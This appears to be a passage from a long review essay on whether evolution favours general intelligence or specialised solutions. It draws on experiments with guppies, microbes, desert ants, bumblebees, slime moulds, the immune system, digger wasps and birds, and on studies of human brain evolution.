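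Researchers dispute what the learning tests show. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether the larger brains were responsible for better learning, and *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) defended that interpretation against them. Personality is another possible explanation. *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation* (Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues, 2014) found that larger-brained fish had more proactive personalities. A bolder fish might explore an unfamiliar tank sooner and so find the food first, even if it learned no faster.

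In the test most relevant to environmental change, the researchers repeatedly swapped the rewarded and unrewarded options for 96 female guppies. An animal that works out the pattern can switch after a single mistake instead of learning each swap from scratch. Large-brained fish learned and remembered better overall, but they were no more likely to use such an efficient strategy. Brains about 15 per cent larger seem to have improved the guppies' existing ability without making it more general.

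The experiment doesn't show under what conditions larger brains evolve in nature, because the researchers chose the parents by brain weight, regardless of how the fish used their brains.

### Microbes that anticipate change

Some organisms prepare for change without a nervous system. As the bacterium *Escherichia coli* passes through the gut, it encounters the sugar lactose, then maltose about three hours later. Amir Mitchell and colleagues showed in 2009 that lactose also switches on the genes for digesting maltose, so the bacteria are ready before the maltose arrives. They also grew bacteria in constant lactose without maltose. *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis* notes that these populations lost both the early response and its advantage, which suggests that unnecessary preparation reduces fitness.

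Similarly, Mitchell and colleagues found that stresses typical of early fermentation make domesticated yeast resistant to later ones, but not the reverse, as *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* describes. This suggests that the yeast has adapted to the order of the stresses, and isn't just generally tougher after any stress. The same paper describes *E. coli* that respond to heat by also preparing for low oxygen, a combination they encounter when they enter a mammal's gut. After repeated heat shocks in constant high oxygen, the bacteria evolved to respond to heat alone.

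In these experiments, selection removed anticipation. *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli* tested whether selection could also produce it. The researchers exposed bacteria alternately to the sugar rhamnose and the toxic herbicide paraquat for about 850 generations. The evolved bacteria coped better with paraquat if they had just encountered rhamnose.

The evidence for anticipation in bacteria is still limited. *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli* counted only two earlier studies that had reported it in this species. *Biological Prescience* points out that Mitchell and colleagues did not directly measure how much sooner the bacteria could digest maltose.

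An individual bacterium does not learn that maltose follows lactose, as we might assume of an animal that did the same thing. Selection over many generations has built that order into its genes, and it would keep preparing for the wrong sugar if the order were reversed. So even when conditions change within a lifetime, selection can favour a specialised solution, provided the change follows the same pattern every time.

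### Generalists and specialists in varying conditions

Selection experiments test Goldfeder and colleagues' biological premise that generalists can't match specialists by keeping some populations in constant conditions and others in varying ones. Rees Kassen reviewed such experiments in 2002 and found that constant conditions usually produced specialists and varying conditions usually produced generalists. *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach*, a more recent study of yeast, describes the same tendency but adds that researchers have often failed to find the expected disadvantage of being a generalist.

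*Adaptation costs to constant and alternating polluted environments* compared nematode worms that had evolved for 22 generations with uranium, with salt, or with the two in alternation. In both uranium and salt, worms from the alternating populations were at least as fertile as those from either specialised group. The paper cites a similar result for viruses, in which populations that alternated between two hosts adapted just as well as populations kept on one.

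Some experiments do find trade-offs. In *Experimental evolution of specialization by a microsporidian parasite*, parasites that evolved in a constant population of mosquitoes became specialists and were less successful at infecting other hosts. This doesn't prove that a generalist must do worse than a specialist on the specialist's own host. A mutation may help in one environment and make no difference in another. In that case, a specialist has a narrow range only because it wasn't selected for a wider one.

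If breadth often has no measurable cost, why are there so many specialists? *The problem of mediocre generalists* traces this question to the ecologist Richard Levins, who argued that adapting to several environments must have some cost. Another possible reason, mentioned in the yeast study, is that specialisation may evolve faster. In that study's experiment, fluctuating selection helped populations find adaptations that worked well across conditions but were difficult to reach. This supports a limited form of the reachability reading, since varied conditions can help populations reach broad solutions they might otherwise miss.

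"Generalist" has a modest meaning in this research. *Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment* classes a strain of *E. coli* as a generalist if its growth rate improves at both 15°C and 43°C. Such a strain tolerates two known conditions but might not tolerate a third. These results therefore weaken the general claim that breadth must reduce performance, but they don't show that general intelligence could evolve with as little loss of performance.

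### How far the experiments are from general intelligence

Mery and Kawecki's published results cover 51 generations, or about two years. The human lineage separated from that of chimpanzees at least six million years ago, or about 240,000 generations at 25 years each. Richard Lenski's experiment with *E. coli* has run for more than 70,000 generations, but in nearly constant conditions and with an organism that has no neurons.

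Most of the rapid gains in these animals probably came from genetic variants that were already present. Kotrschal's group infers this from how quickly brain size responded, and Mery and Kawecki suspect that their flies stopped improving because they had lost genetic variation. A new kind of mental ability might require many new mutations, and a few dozen generations leave little time for them to arise.

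General intelligence would also have helped little in these tasks. A fly that reasoned about why quinine appeared in the jelly would have done no better than one that remembered where it was. To test whether selection produces general intelligence, researchers would have to keep presenting animals with unfamiliar problems that no single stored association could solve, probably for thousands of generations. Ten thousand generations of fruit flies would take more than 380 years at Mery and Kawecki's 14 days per generation.

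## Studies of organisms that solve hard problems by specialised means

Over millions of years, natural selection has produced some species that do things people can do only with instruments or long training. Any such species whose abilities are of little use for anything else is evidence against the view that hard problems require general intelligence. The strength of that evidence depends on how the solution works and on what happens when conditions leave their normal range.

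### How desert ants find their way home

*Cataglyphis* ants live in the deserts of North Africa and may search for food more than 10,000 body lengths from their nest, according to *Two distance memories in desert ants*. An ant's outward path winds, often over ground without landmarks, yet the ant runs home in a nearly straight line. It has to use its own movements to work out where the nest is.

Ants find their way back to the nest by path integration, which means keeping a running total of their movements. For each short stretch of its path, the ant registers a direction and a distance and adds them to the total. If it ends up 30 metres east and 40 metres north of the nest, the nest is 50 metres away, roughly to the south-west, whatever path it took. The ant needs only two running numbers and no map, however long the trip.

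The ant gets its direction from the sun and from the pattern of polarised light in the sky. Researchers took longer to find out how it measures distance. *Walking on inclines* recounts that they ruled out the energy an ant uses, because ants carrying food judge distance just as well. The movement of the ground across an ant's field of view contributes less than 10 per cent. Henri Piéron had proposed another candidate, a kind of step counter, in 1904.

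Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested this idea in 2006 by changing the length of ants' legs. They trained ants to walk ten metres along a channel to a feeder and caught them there. They glued pig bristles to some ants' legs as stilts and cut other ants' legs short. Then they put each ant in a parallel channel and recorded where it stopped running and started searching for the nest. Each group had 25 ants.

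| Legs | Search point, legs changed at the feeder | Search point on a later trip |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Normal | 10.20 m | not applicable |
| Shortened | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

On the later trip, the ants walked both out and back on their altered legs, so the error cancelled out and they did not have to learn anything about the change.

Stilts made the ants' strides only about 14 per cent longer, but the ants overshot by 50 per cent. To account for this, the researchers had to assume a walking speed of 0.48 metres per second, when ants on stilts averaged 0.29. It is therefore uncertain exactly how the counter works, and *The desert ant odometer* (2007) describes a mechanism that allows for stride length and speed instead of simply counting. Still, it is hard to think of another explanation for errors that go in opposite directions and disappear on the next trip.

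The ants did not allow for being in a different channel, and ran to where they expected the nest to be. An ant that fails to find its nest paces back and forth around the expected spot, which corrects small errors but not a long displacement. Ants do cope with hills. They have always had to walk over uneven ground, but their legs had never grown longer partway through a trip. *Path integration in a three-dimensional world* describes ants that walked ten metres over a series of humps to a feeder six metres away horizontally. On a flat track, they searched for the nest at five metres or less, even after researchers had disabled the sensory hairs that were thought to measure slope.

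### How bumblebees shorten their routes

A bumblebee that visits the same flowers every day can save energy by visiting them in a good order. This resembles the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places. A bee can visit five flowers in 120 orders and 20 flowers in about 2.4 billion billion.

In *Radar Tracking and Motion-Sensitive Cameras on Flowers*, Lihoreau, Raine and colleagues (2012) set out five artificial flowers in a pentagon with 50-metre sides. Bees typically settled on the best order for visiting them after 26 trips, having tried only about 20 of the 120 possible orders. The distance they flew, measured by radar, fell by about 80 per cent between the first trip and the last.

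*A Simple Iterative Model Accurately Captures Complex Trapline Formation by Bumblebees* shows that a simple rule can reproduce how bumblebees develop traplines, which are routes they repeat between flowers. The simulated bee starts with a preference for flying to nearby flowers. Whenever it has visited all the flowers, it compares the length of the trip with its shortest so far, so it never has to evaluate a route it hasn't flown. If the new trip is shorter, the bee becomes more likely to repeat each flight between flowers in that trip.

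This is far from solving the travelling salesman problem. Five flowers in a ring make an easy case, because the best route roughly follows the ring. With more flowers, the rule can settle on a mediocre route if the bee never happens to fly a better one. Bees also don't always want the shortest route. In *Trade-off between travel distance and prioritization of high-reward sites in traplining bumblebees*, they went to an especially rich flower first when this added 18 per cent to the route, but not when it added 42 per cent.

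Bumblebees find a good route between a few flowers with very little computation. *Understanding the Flight of the Bumblebee* (Meadows, 2012) contrasts their simple strategy with computers that compare every possible route, but good programs don't work like that. By 2006 mathematicians had found a tour of 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest. Fast methods can also guarantee a tour within 50 per cent of the shortest if a detour is never shorter than the direct way, as on flat ground.

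Bees can also adapt when the locations of flowers change. When Lihoreau and colleagues replaced one flower with a more distant one, the bees searched around the places they knew, which can help them find the new flower and add it to their route.

### How a slime mould builds a network

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell that has no nerves and can spread over many centimetres. It carries nutrients between food sources through a network of tubes. As with a railway network, the shortest layout splits when one link breaks, and spare links that prevent this add length.

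Its tubes follow a feedback rule, which *PhysarumSpreader* describes. Wider tubes carry more fluid, and tubes that carry more fluid grow wider, while the others shrink. In mathematical models, the flow through a tube is

Q = D × Δp / L,

where D is the tube's conductivity (which rises with its width), Δp is the difference in pressure between its ends, and L is its length.

Suppose two equally wide tubes connect the same food sources, and one is twice as long as the other. The short tube carries twice as much fluid. If each tube's conductivity then adjusts in proportion to its flow, the short tube will carry four times as much as the long one, then eight times. The long tube soon withers, without any part of the organism having to measure or compare the tubes.

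In 2010, Atsushi Tero, Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues placed 36 food sources on a plate in the positions of cities around Tokyo. Over about 26 hours, the slime mould pruned its tubes into a network comparable to the real railway in cost, efficiency and fault tolerance, according to *Thoughts from the forest floor*. In the researchers' model, some spare links survive because the flow keeps switching between different pairs of food sources, which sends enough fluid through links off the main routes to maintain them.

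Matching the railway doesn't show that the slime mould's network was close to the best possible. Engineers extended the railway over many decades, around towns and lines that already existed, and nobody designed it as a whole to minimise cost for a given level of safety. People also helped the slime mould by turning a planning problem into one about food on a plate. It could not have dealt with land prices or passengers' complaints unless someone had first found a way to express these in a form it could respond to.

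The Physarum rule can be useful without the organism. In *Transportation Network with Fluctuating Input/Output Designed by the Bio-Inspired Physarum Algorithm*, Watanabe and Takamatsu (2014) use it to design networks for fluctuating conditions. They note that engineers have mostly applied the rule under static conditions, whereas demand on a power grid varies by the day, week and year.

### How the immune system learns

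Ants and slime moulds inherit procedures that suit familiar conditions. The vertebrate immune system has a harder task because it must recognise viruses and bacteria that neither the animal nor its ancestors have encountered. It does this through a selection process inside the body.

White blood cells called B cells make antibodies, proteins that bind to particular molecular shapes. Each B cell builds its antibody genes by joining segments at random. One part of the antibody uses three types of segment. A person inherits about 40 usable segments of the first type, 23 of the second and 6 of the third, which gives 5,520 combinations. The other part has about 320 combinations, so together there are roughly 1.8 million. Random changes where the segments join increase the number enormously.

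When a pathogen enters the body, the few B cells whose antibodies fit it multiply. As they divide, their antibody genes mutate at about a million times the normal rate. Cells whose antibodies bind more tightly are more likely to survive and divide again, so the fit improves over several weeks. Some of these cells live for years, which makes the response to a second infection much faster.

In 1958, Gustav Nossal and Joshua Lederberg tested whether one cell could make antibodies against different invaders. They immunised rats against two kinds of *Salmonella* and examined several hundred cells one at a time. About 60 of the cells made antibodies that stopped one kind or the other from swimming, but no cell stopped both. The immune system therefore handles many different invaders with a huge population of narrowly specialised cells, which it keeps renewing.

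The adaptive immune system is a specialised solution, although it is very general within its domain. Karl Landsteiner showed in the early twentieth century that animals can make antibodies even to synthetic chemicals attached to proteins, although their ancestors could never have encountered these chemicals. But every task the system can learn is of one type, finding a molecule that binds to a given shape.

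The immune system also has trouble with unusual kinds of change. A first response takes a week or more, and HIV mutates so quickly that antibodies often lag behind. In people with hay fever, the immune system attacks harmless pollen. Memory can be a disadvantage, because a person exposed to a new strain of influenza may mainly produce antibodies suited to an older one.

### The digger wasp

The best-known story about rigid insect behaviour is about the digger wasp *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to the entrance of her burrow and leaves it there while she checks inside. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres away during the check, she drags it back and checks the burrow again. In the popular version, she can never break out of this loop. Hofstadter, who had predicted that chess would take general intelligence, coined the word "sphexish" for such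 mindless behaviour, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for 30 years.

The Sphex wasp is said to inspect its burrow again each time an experimenter moves its prey. In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced this claim to the French naturalist Henri Fabre and found that the experiments had given mixed results from the start.

| Observer | Wasp | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis* | One wasp repeated the check 40 times, but wasps in another colony soon stopped |
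| George and Elizabeth Peckham, about 1900 | *Sphex ichneumonea* | One wasp stopped after four, four and seven repeats on different days |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Three or four repeats at most |
| Brockmann, 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus* | Of 31 wasps, 12 repeated it all 15 times and ten broke out of the loop |

Cognitive scientists took the story from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. Keijzer found that Wooldridge's probable source described the Peckhams' contrary result in the same paragraph, but Wooldridge left it out.

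The check may also be more useful than it looks. Teschner noted that some wasps use it to turn round inside the burrow so they can pull the prey in. Jane Brockmann thought repeating the check was almost certainly adaptive, because prey can get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards.

Keijzer is right that the story misrepresents wasps in general, but 12 of Brockmann's wasps did repeat the check every time, so the repetition Fabre saw was not an anomaly. A specialised solution can include both rigid and flexible behaviour. The wasps that Baerends studied looked after several nests at once. After a single inspection, a wasp adjusted the number of caterpillars she brought to that nest, and the effect could last until the next day. This memory is impressive, but as far as anyone knows, the wasps use it only to feed larvae.

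### Bees that move balls and open boxes

Bumblebees are better evidence that a supposed specialist can be flexible, because researchers have given them tasks with no obvious counterpart in nature. In *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior* (2017), Loukola, Perry and colleagues rewarded bees for moving a small ball to a target. The researchers glued down two of three balls, so trained bees demonstrated the task with the farthest one (Scientific American, *Bees Learn Soccer from Their Buddies*). When all three balls could move, bees that had watched used the closest one, even if it was a different colour, which shows that they had learned the goal and did not simply copy the demonstrator's movements.

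Puzzle-box experiments show the extent and limits of this flexibility. Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023) found in *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning* that some bees could open a simple box without having seen another bee do it. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) used a two-step box, in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, before it could push a red tab to reach sugar. Three colonies without a demonstrator had access to closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours in total, and no bee opened one.

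The demonstrators learned the first step only when the researchers temporarily put sugar under the blue tab, but five of 15 observers learned the whole sequence from them without any reward for the first step. All five had watched a demonstrator that squeezed past both tabs in one movement. Five other observers watched demonstrators that made two separate pushes, and none of them succeeded. Bridges and colleagues suggest that squeezing effectively merged the steps, and that observers following close behind made the same movement. If so, the bees may have succeeded by ordinary association, without understanding why the blue tab mattered.

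In June 2026, Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and colleagues published a test in which bees had no demonstrator to learn from. It was an insect version of an experiment in which chimpanzees stacked boxes to reach a banana. The bees had learned to associate a blue artificial flower with sugar. The researchers then moved the flower to the ceiling of a chamber that was too low for the bees to fly in but too high for them to reach the flower from the floor. A bee could reach it by rolling a foam ball underneath and climbing on top.

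Prisco's *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment* reports that about 75 per cent of the bees with full preliminary experience succeeded, while bees that knew only the flower, or neither object, did not. Because bees like rolling balls, the successful ones might have moved the ball into place by chance, so the researchers also hid the flower. Refractor's *Bumblebees can solve problems like big-brained vertebrates* reports that 16 of 22 bees moved the ball through an opening in a barrier to a flower they could not see from where the ball started. In another test, 23 of 30 rolled it into the correct one of two hidden compartments. Thirty bees choosing at random would do that well in only about one in 380 such tests.

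This is strong evidence that the bees remembered a goal and moved the ball towards it. The evidence that the task was completely new to them is weaker. Bhambore told Refractor that the bees "had never been trained to roll the ball", but before the test they had pushed the ball off the flower to get sugar. They already knew that moving the ball could give them access to sugar, and had to discover that they should move it towards the flower and climb on it. Bhambore also told Scientific American, in *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems*, that the team had not yet tested whether bees understand the physical properties of objects.

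A complex environment may not encourage such inventiveness. McWaters, Kearsley and colleagues (2026), in *Bumble bees that follow a stricter routine innovate less*, gave bees artificial flowers of unfamiliar shapes. In a cluttered arena, bees took longer to find the flowers and were less likely to land on them. The link between stricter routines and less innovation may mean that the habits that make a bee efficient on a familiar route also make it slower to try something new, though a correlation between individuals can't prove this.

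### Why these problems suit specialised solutions

An ant can find its way home, and a slime mould can build a good transport network, without general intelligence, so the necessity reading is false for the problems these organisms normally face. The bees' flexibility doesn't change this, because the rule that accounts for their routes doesn't rely on it. The optimality reading could still be true, since most of these solutions are approximate and better ones might exist.

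Specialised solutions do not necessarily suffice for every problem known to be hard. The travelling salesman problem is hard because the work that exact methods need can grow extremely fast as places are added, but a bee that visits five flowers faces an easy instance of it. Animals may rarely need to solve the hard instances exactly to survive.

Natural selection has also had more than 100 million years to act on ants, and ants that forage alone have had to find their way home after every trip. The sun's path across the sky and the length of an ant's legs during a trip were predictable enough for selection to produce a fixed procedure that relies on them.

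Biologists chose these species because they do something well. We can't estimate from such a sample how often a hard problem has a good specialised solution, because a problem that no species has solved rarely becomes a famous case in biology.

The immune system comes closest to handling new problems without a long evolutionary search for each one, because the body can quickly test antibodies from millions of cells in parallel, each of which either binds to its target or doesn't. Someone running a company for a year can't do the same, because most decisions allow only one attempt and the results may take months. Without tests that are fast and use few resources, a solver needs either answers that already fit the situation or some way of predicting which untested option will work.

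## Comparisons of brains and flexibility across species

Ants and slime moulds show that a specialised solution can be enough, but not how often broader abilities evolve. General intelligence may evolve fairly often if many animals have some of it, but it may be a fluke if only humans do. Biologists have looked for general intelligence by testing individuals and species on many tasks.

### Whether other animals have general intelligence

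People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a common factor, *g*, which typically accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in people's test results. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed the search for a similar factor in other animals. These are some of the studies they covered.

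| Animals | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 241 mice | Five learning tasks | One factor, 38% of variation |
| 60 mice | Six learning and memory tasks | No general factor |
| 30 rhesus macaques | Six learning and memory tasks | One factor, 48% |
| 68 border collies | Six tasks, four of them detours | One factor, 17% |
| 16 New Zealand robins | Six tasks | One factor, 34% |
| 99 chimpanzees | 13 physical and social tasks | One general factor |
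| 106 chimpanzees | 15 physical and social tasks | Two factors, no general one |
| 62 primate species | Published reports of five behaviours, such as tool use | One factor, 65% |
| 99 individuals of seven primate species | 17 tasks | No general factor |

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because chance correlations are large in small samples. Even if six abilities were unrelated, the leading factor in a sample of 16 birds would account for about a third of the variation. Better evidence is that all the tasks correlate positively and that the pattern recurs in new samples. Burkart and colleagues add that the percentage rises when the animals in a sample are very different from one another, as lemurs and great apes are.

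In 2020, Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues averaged 555 correlations between pairs of tasks in animals. The average was 0.185, so an animal's result on one task accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in another. By comparison, the average correlation would be about 0.33 if one factor accounted for 40 per cent of the variation across ten equally related tests.

The evidence from mice is the most detailed. Mice with a higher *g* were better at finding an efficient way to search a complex maze and at working out by exclusion what a new item meant. Training their working memory raised their *g*, and differences in anxiety, senses or strength did not explain it. Among primates, species that scored higher on the common factor also had better self-control. After allowing for shared ancestry, one measure accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation in the other, though the comparison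 included only 11 species.

Several commentaries published with the review accept that the correlations exist but doubt that general intelligence causes them. Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch point out that harmful mutations often damage several abilities at once, which would make those abilities correlate even in an animal whose mind had only separate specialised parts. Similarly, neglected cars tend to have worse brakes, lights and engines than well-kept ones, although no part of a car produces general quality. Ruben Arslan and colleagues note that people's test scores also correlate with their health and height, which fits this explanation. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) go further and call general intelligence a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait.

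Burkart and colleagues argue that if animals had only separate specialised abilities, each species should be good at whatever its own way of life demanded, and no species should do better than others across all kinds of task. But Arden and Zietsch observe that larger or faster brains could improve many separate abilities together. Federica Amici and colleagues suggest that animals may instead have several fairly broad abilities, such as memory and inference, each useful for many problems.

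The results probably show that some animals do better than others across a range of laboratory tasks, but that is much less than being able to handle unfamiliar kinds of task. A more direct test would be to train animals to solve a problem in one domain and see whether those with a higher *g* apply the solution in another domain more often. Burkart and colleagues recommend this test but found no study that had done it in rodents or primates. *“Birdbrains” should not be ignored in studying the evolution of g* (2017) also criticises their review for relying heavily on mammals when there is substantial evidence from birds.

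### Specialised modules and general learning

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, argue that even the human mind consists largely of modules, specialised mechanisms that evolved to solve recurring problems such as recognising faces or detecting cheats. They argue that a purely general mechanism would have too much to work out. It would have to decide which information was relevant and then choose among an enormous number of actions, often in a hurry. With ten possible actions at each of six steps, there are a million sequences to consider. Experience would also be a poor guide to reproductive success. An animal can't learn from its own life that mating with a sibling produces less healthy grandchildren, because the evidence arrives too late.

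Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald replied in 2005 that natural selection can set an animal's goals without fixing how it reaches them. An animal that finds food rewarding and injury painful can judge its actions without knowing anything about its descendants. It can use general learning and reasoning to reach an old goal in surroundings its ancestors never met. Chiappe and MacDonald think such surroundings were common enough in human evolution for selection to favour general mechanisms.

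This deals with the problem of late evidence better than the problem of search, since an animal that wants food still has a million sequences to choose from. Burkart and colleagues argue that social learning narrows the choice. A young ape that follows its mother pays attention to whatever she handles, and young marmosets and orangutans avoid objects they haven't seen a familiar animal use. A general learner can therefore be practical if it inherits a few biases about what to pay attention to and whom to copy.

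Skills that look like modules can also come from general learning. With practice, people solve algebraic equations quickly and with little effort, though nobody inherits a module for algebra. Chimpanzees from communities that use sticks as tools readily see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities don't. Burkart and colleagues call such skills secondary modules. Secondary modules make the debate harder to settle, because an adult with narrow, automatic skills may have acquired them through a broad ability to learn. In that case, the distinction between a specialised solver and the more general system that produced it applies within a single animal.

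Some abilities seem to be narrow from the start. Hyenas' social skills match those of the larger monkeys and apes, but there is no evidence that hyenas are comparably good at anything else. Birds that store food often have excellent memories for places without being unusually good at other tasks. Burkart and colleagues' example, the digger wasp, is a poor one because it comes from Wooldridge's misleading account.

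### Large brains in new places

If broad mental ability is useful when conditions change, animals with larger brains should cope better in unfamiliar or variable places. Biologists call this the cognitive buffer hypothesis. They usually test it with relative brain size, which is how much larger or smaller an animal's brain is than expected for its body size.

Species released outside their native range provide a natural experiment. In 2005, Daniel Sol and colleagues analysed 645 introductions of 195 bird species. They allowed for the effort people put into each introduction and for shared ancestry, since closely related species are not independent cases. Birds with relatively larger brains were more likely to establish themselves. They were also more innovative, for example in trying new foods, and this seemed to account for their advantage.

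Later studies mostly agree, but the effect is modest. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* examined 247 species and found that more innovative ones were more likely to become established (p = 0.002), again after allowing for ancestry. The reported statistics correspond to a correlation of only about 0.2. *Smart Moves* (2011) found that introduced amphibians and reptiles with larger brains did better in six of seven regions of the world. The exception was Australasia, where smaller-brained species did better, perhaps because resources there are scarce.

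*Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* (2023) found no detectable link between a parrot species' brain size and whether it was breeding in the contiguous United States. Only the time since the species first arrived predicted breeding. The analysis was simple and left out the number of birds released and the local temperature. Parrots also have large brains for birds, so a comparison among them may miss an advantage they all share.

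### Whether variable habitats produce large brains

Birds that live in variable habitats tend to have larger brains. *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* (2016) found this pattern in more than 1,200 species, although environmental variation explained little in some lineages. Species with a broad ecology also had larger brains, while long-distance migrants tended to have smaller ones.

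A different analysis points to causes other than variability. In *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, Hardie and Cooney (2022) compared 1,886 bird species. How mature chicks are at hatching and how adults forage both had highly significant effects on brain size. Hardie and Cooney suggest that difficult foraging movements favour larger brains, and a brain that evolved for skilled movement needn't be good at solving unfamiliar problems. They also tested the social brain hypothesis, that complex social lives favour larger brains, and found effects opposite to those it predicts.

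Even a strong association between large brains and variable habitats wouldn't show that the habitats came first. In 2017, Trevor Fristoe, Andrew Iwaniuk and Carlos Botero found that large-brained groups of birds had evolved in relatively stable environments and later moved into variable ones. In variable environments, their populations also fluctuated less than those of small-brained birds. Birding Wire reported that this left open why ravens, or humans, evolved big brains.

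This weakens the argument that a changing environment produces intelligence. Variability may mainly determine which existing animals survive in a place. The case for the reachability reading then depends on what favoured large brains in the stable habitats, and comparisons with variable habitats provide little evidence about that.

### Small brains in the same habitats

Grouse live all year in some of the coldest and least predictable parts of the northern hemisphere, yet their brains are among the smallest of any birds relative to body size. Fristoe and Botero (2019), in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, showed that grouse are part of a wider pattern. They divided the world into six climatic regions and compared the birds in each with 10,000 random samples from a global pool of 1,280 non-migratory species. In the regions with the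 harshest and most variable winters, both very large and very small brains were more common than expected, and medium-sized brains were almost absent.

A separate sample of 623 migratory species had no such gap, which suggests that winter is responsible, since migrants leave before then. Large-brained residents, which include crows, owls and woodpeckers, can get through the winter by storing food, foraging in groups or switching between ways of finding food. The small-brained residents eat buds, twigs and conifer needles, which are easy to find in almost any conditions but require a large gut to digest. They also tend to have large bodies, which hold more fat and lose heat more slowly, and to lay many eggs, so their populations can recover after a bad winter.

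A bird can't easily combine the two strategies, because brains and guts both use a lot of energy and large-brained chicks need long care. Fristoe and Botero measured how the upper limits of diet and reproduction changed with relative brain size. In 272 species, the maximum number of eggs per year fell steeply as relative brain size increased, with a slope nearly ten times its standard error. The maximum share of leaves, twigs and similar material in the diet also fell, but the slope was only about 2.5 times its standard error in 1,304 species. That slope wasn't statistically significant when they calculated relative brain size without allowing for ancestry.

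Ancestry also complicates the main result. Fristoe and Botero accounted for it when they calculated each bird's relative brain size, using 1,000 possible family trees, but they treated every species as independent in their random samples. The small-brained strategy clearly works, but if most of the small-brained birds in cold regions are grouse and their relatives, it may have arisen only once or twice, however many species now use it.

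Grouse are a real example of the tolerant type that can outcompete a learner in a changing environment. They survive bad winters without having to predict them or find clever ways around them. The lack of birds with medium-sized brains also matters for the reachability reading. Fristoe and Botero suggest that a medium-sized brain is too small to solve the problems of winter but uses energy that a bird could otherwise put into its gut or its eggs. If so, a small-brained lineage in such a place could not evolve a large brain by small steps, because the first steps would make it worse off. Large brains might work very well there but have to evolve somewhere else.

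### Climate, ecology and culture in human evolution

The palaeoanthropologist Rick Potts has argued since the 1990s that human ancestors became flexible because their climate kept changing. As East Africa swung between wet and dry periods, he argues, selection repeatedly favoured individuals that could cope with many conditions over those that depended on one set. In 2020, Potts and colleagues published an environmental record of about a million years, from a core drilled in southern Kenya, which showed that water and vegetation became much less reliable from about 400,000 years ago. At some point between 500,000 and 320,000 years ago, people at a nearby site replaced the large handaxes they had made for hundreds of thousands of years with smaller, more varied tools.

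The timing fits, but one such change at one place could be a coincidence. Manuel Will and colleagues tested the idea more broadly in 2021 by comparing human fossils from the last million years with reconstructions of the climate where each individual lived. Most of the environmental measures didn't predict brain size. Long-term variability in rainfall did, but it explained little of the variation in brain size, and larger brains tended to come from more stable places. These findings don't refute Potts's hypothesis, because it concerns flexible behaviour and skulls are a poor measure of that. But they make a simple link between climatic variability and larger brains unlikely, at least in the last million years.

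Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner modelled the problem mathematically in 2018. Simulated individuals divide their energy between brain, body and reproduction as they grow. A larger brain uses more energy but provides skills that individuals use to gain energy by solving four types of problem: finding food alone, finding food with others, competing with other individuals, and competing as a group with other groups. The researchers looked for the mixture of problems that led to brains and bodies of human size, and found that it was 60 per cent problems faced alone, 30 per cent cooperative problems and 10 per cent competition between groups, with no competition between individuals.

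In this model, cooperation tends to make brains smaller because individuals can rely on their partners' skills. Problems faced alone make brains larger, but only if more skill keeps bringing substantial benefits. González-Forero and Gardner think culture may have made this possible by giving people more to learn. The percentages describe what reproduces human brain size under the model's assumptions about how brains use energy and produce skills, and are not measurements of the past.

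In 2024, González-Forero extended the model to follow evolution over time. In the model, brains grew from the size of an early hominin's to that of a modern human's even though selection did not favour brain size itself. Genes that led to larger brains also led to more mature egg follicles late in development, and selection favoured the follicles. This link arose only under certain conditions, including a challenging environment and what seemed to be accumulating culture. If anything like this happened, our brain size depended on how our ancestors' bodies developed as well as on the difficulty of the problems they faced.

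Another view is that much of what looks like individual intelligence is accumulated culture. In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died at Cooper Creek in Australia, where Aboriginal people lived well on local plants that had to be prepared in a particular way. The explorers had human brains but lacked the knowledge that Aboriginal people had built up over generations. Burkart and colleagues apply a similar idea to animals in general. A larger brain uses a lot of energy, so it is more likely to be worthwhile for an animal that can learn useful skills by copying others.

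In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 two-year-old children. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on tasks about space, quantity and causes, but much better than both kinds of ape on social tasks, such as learning from a demonstration. This suggests that a fairly specialised talent for learning from others develops first and makes much of our breadth of ability possible. However, the children were far from fully grown, and human experimenters ran the social tasks, which probably put the apes at a disadvantage.

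Stone tools suggest that accumulated culture came too late to explain the early growth of human brains. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault (2024) counted the steps needed to make tools from the last 3.3 million years. They found that the number did not rise well beyond what people could plausibly invent for themselves until about 600,000 years ago, when our ancestors' brains were already more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's. But culture may have accumulated earlier in wood, plant fibre or cooking, which rarely leave traces.

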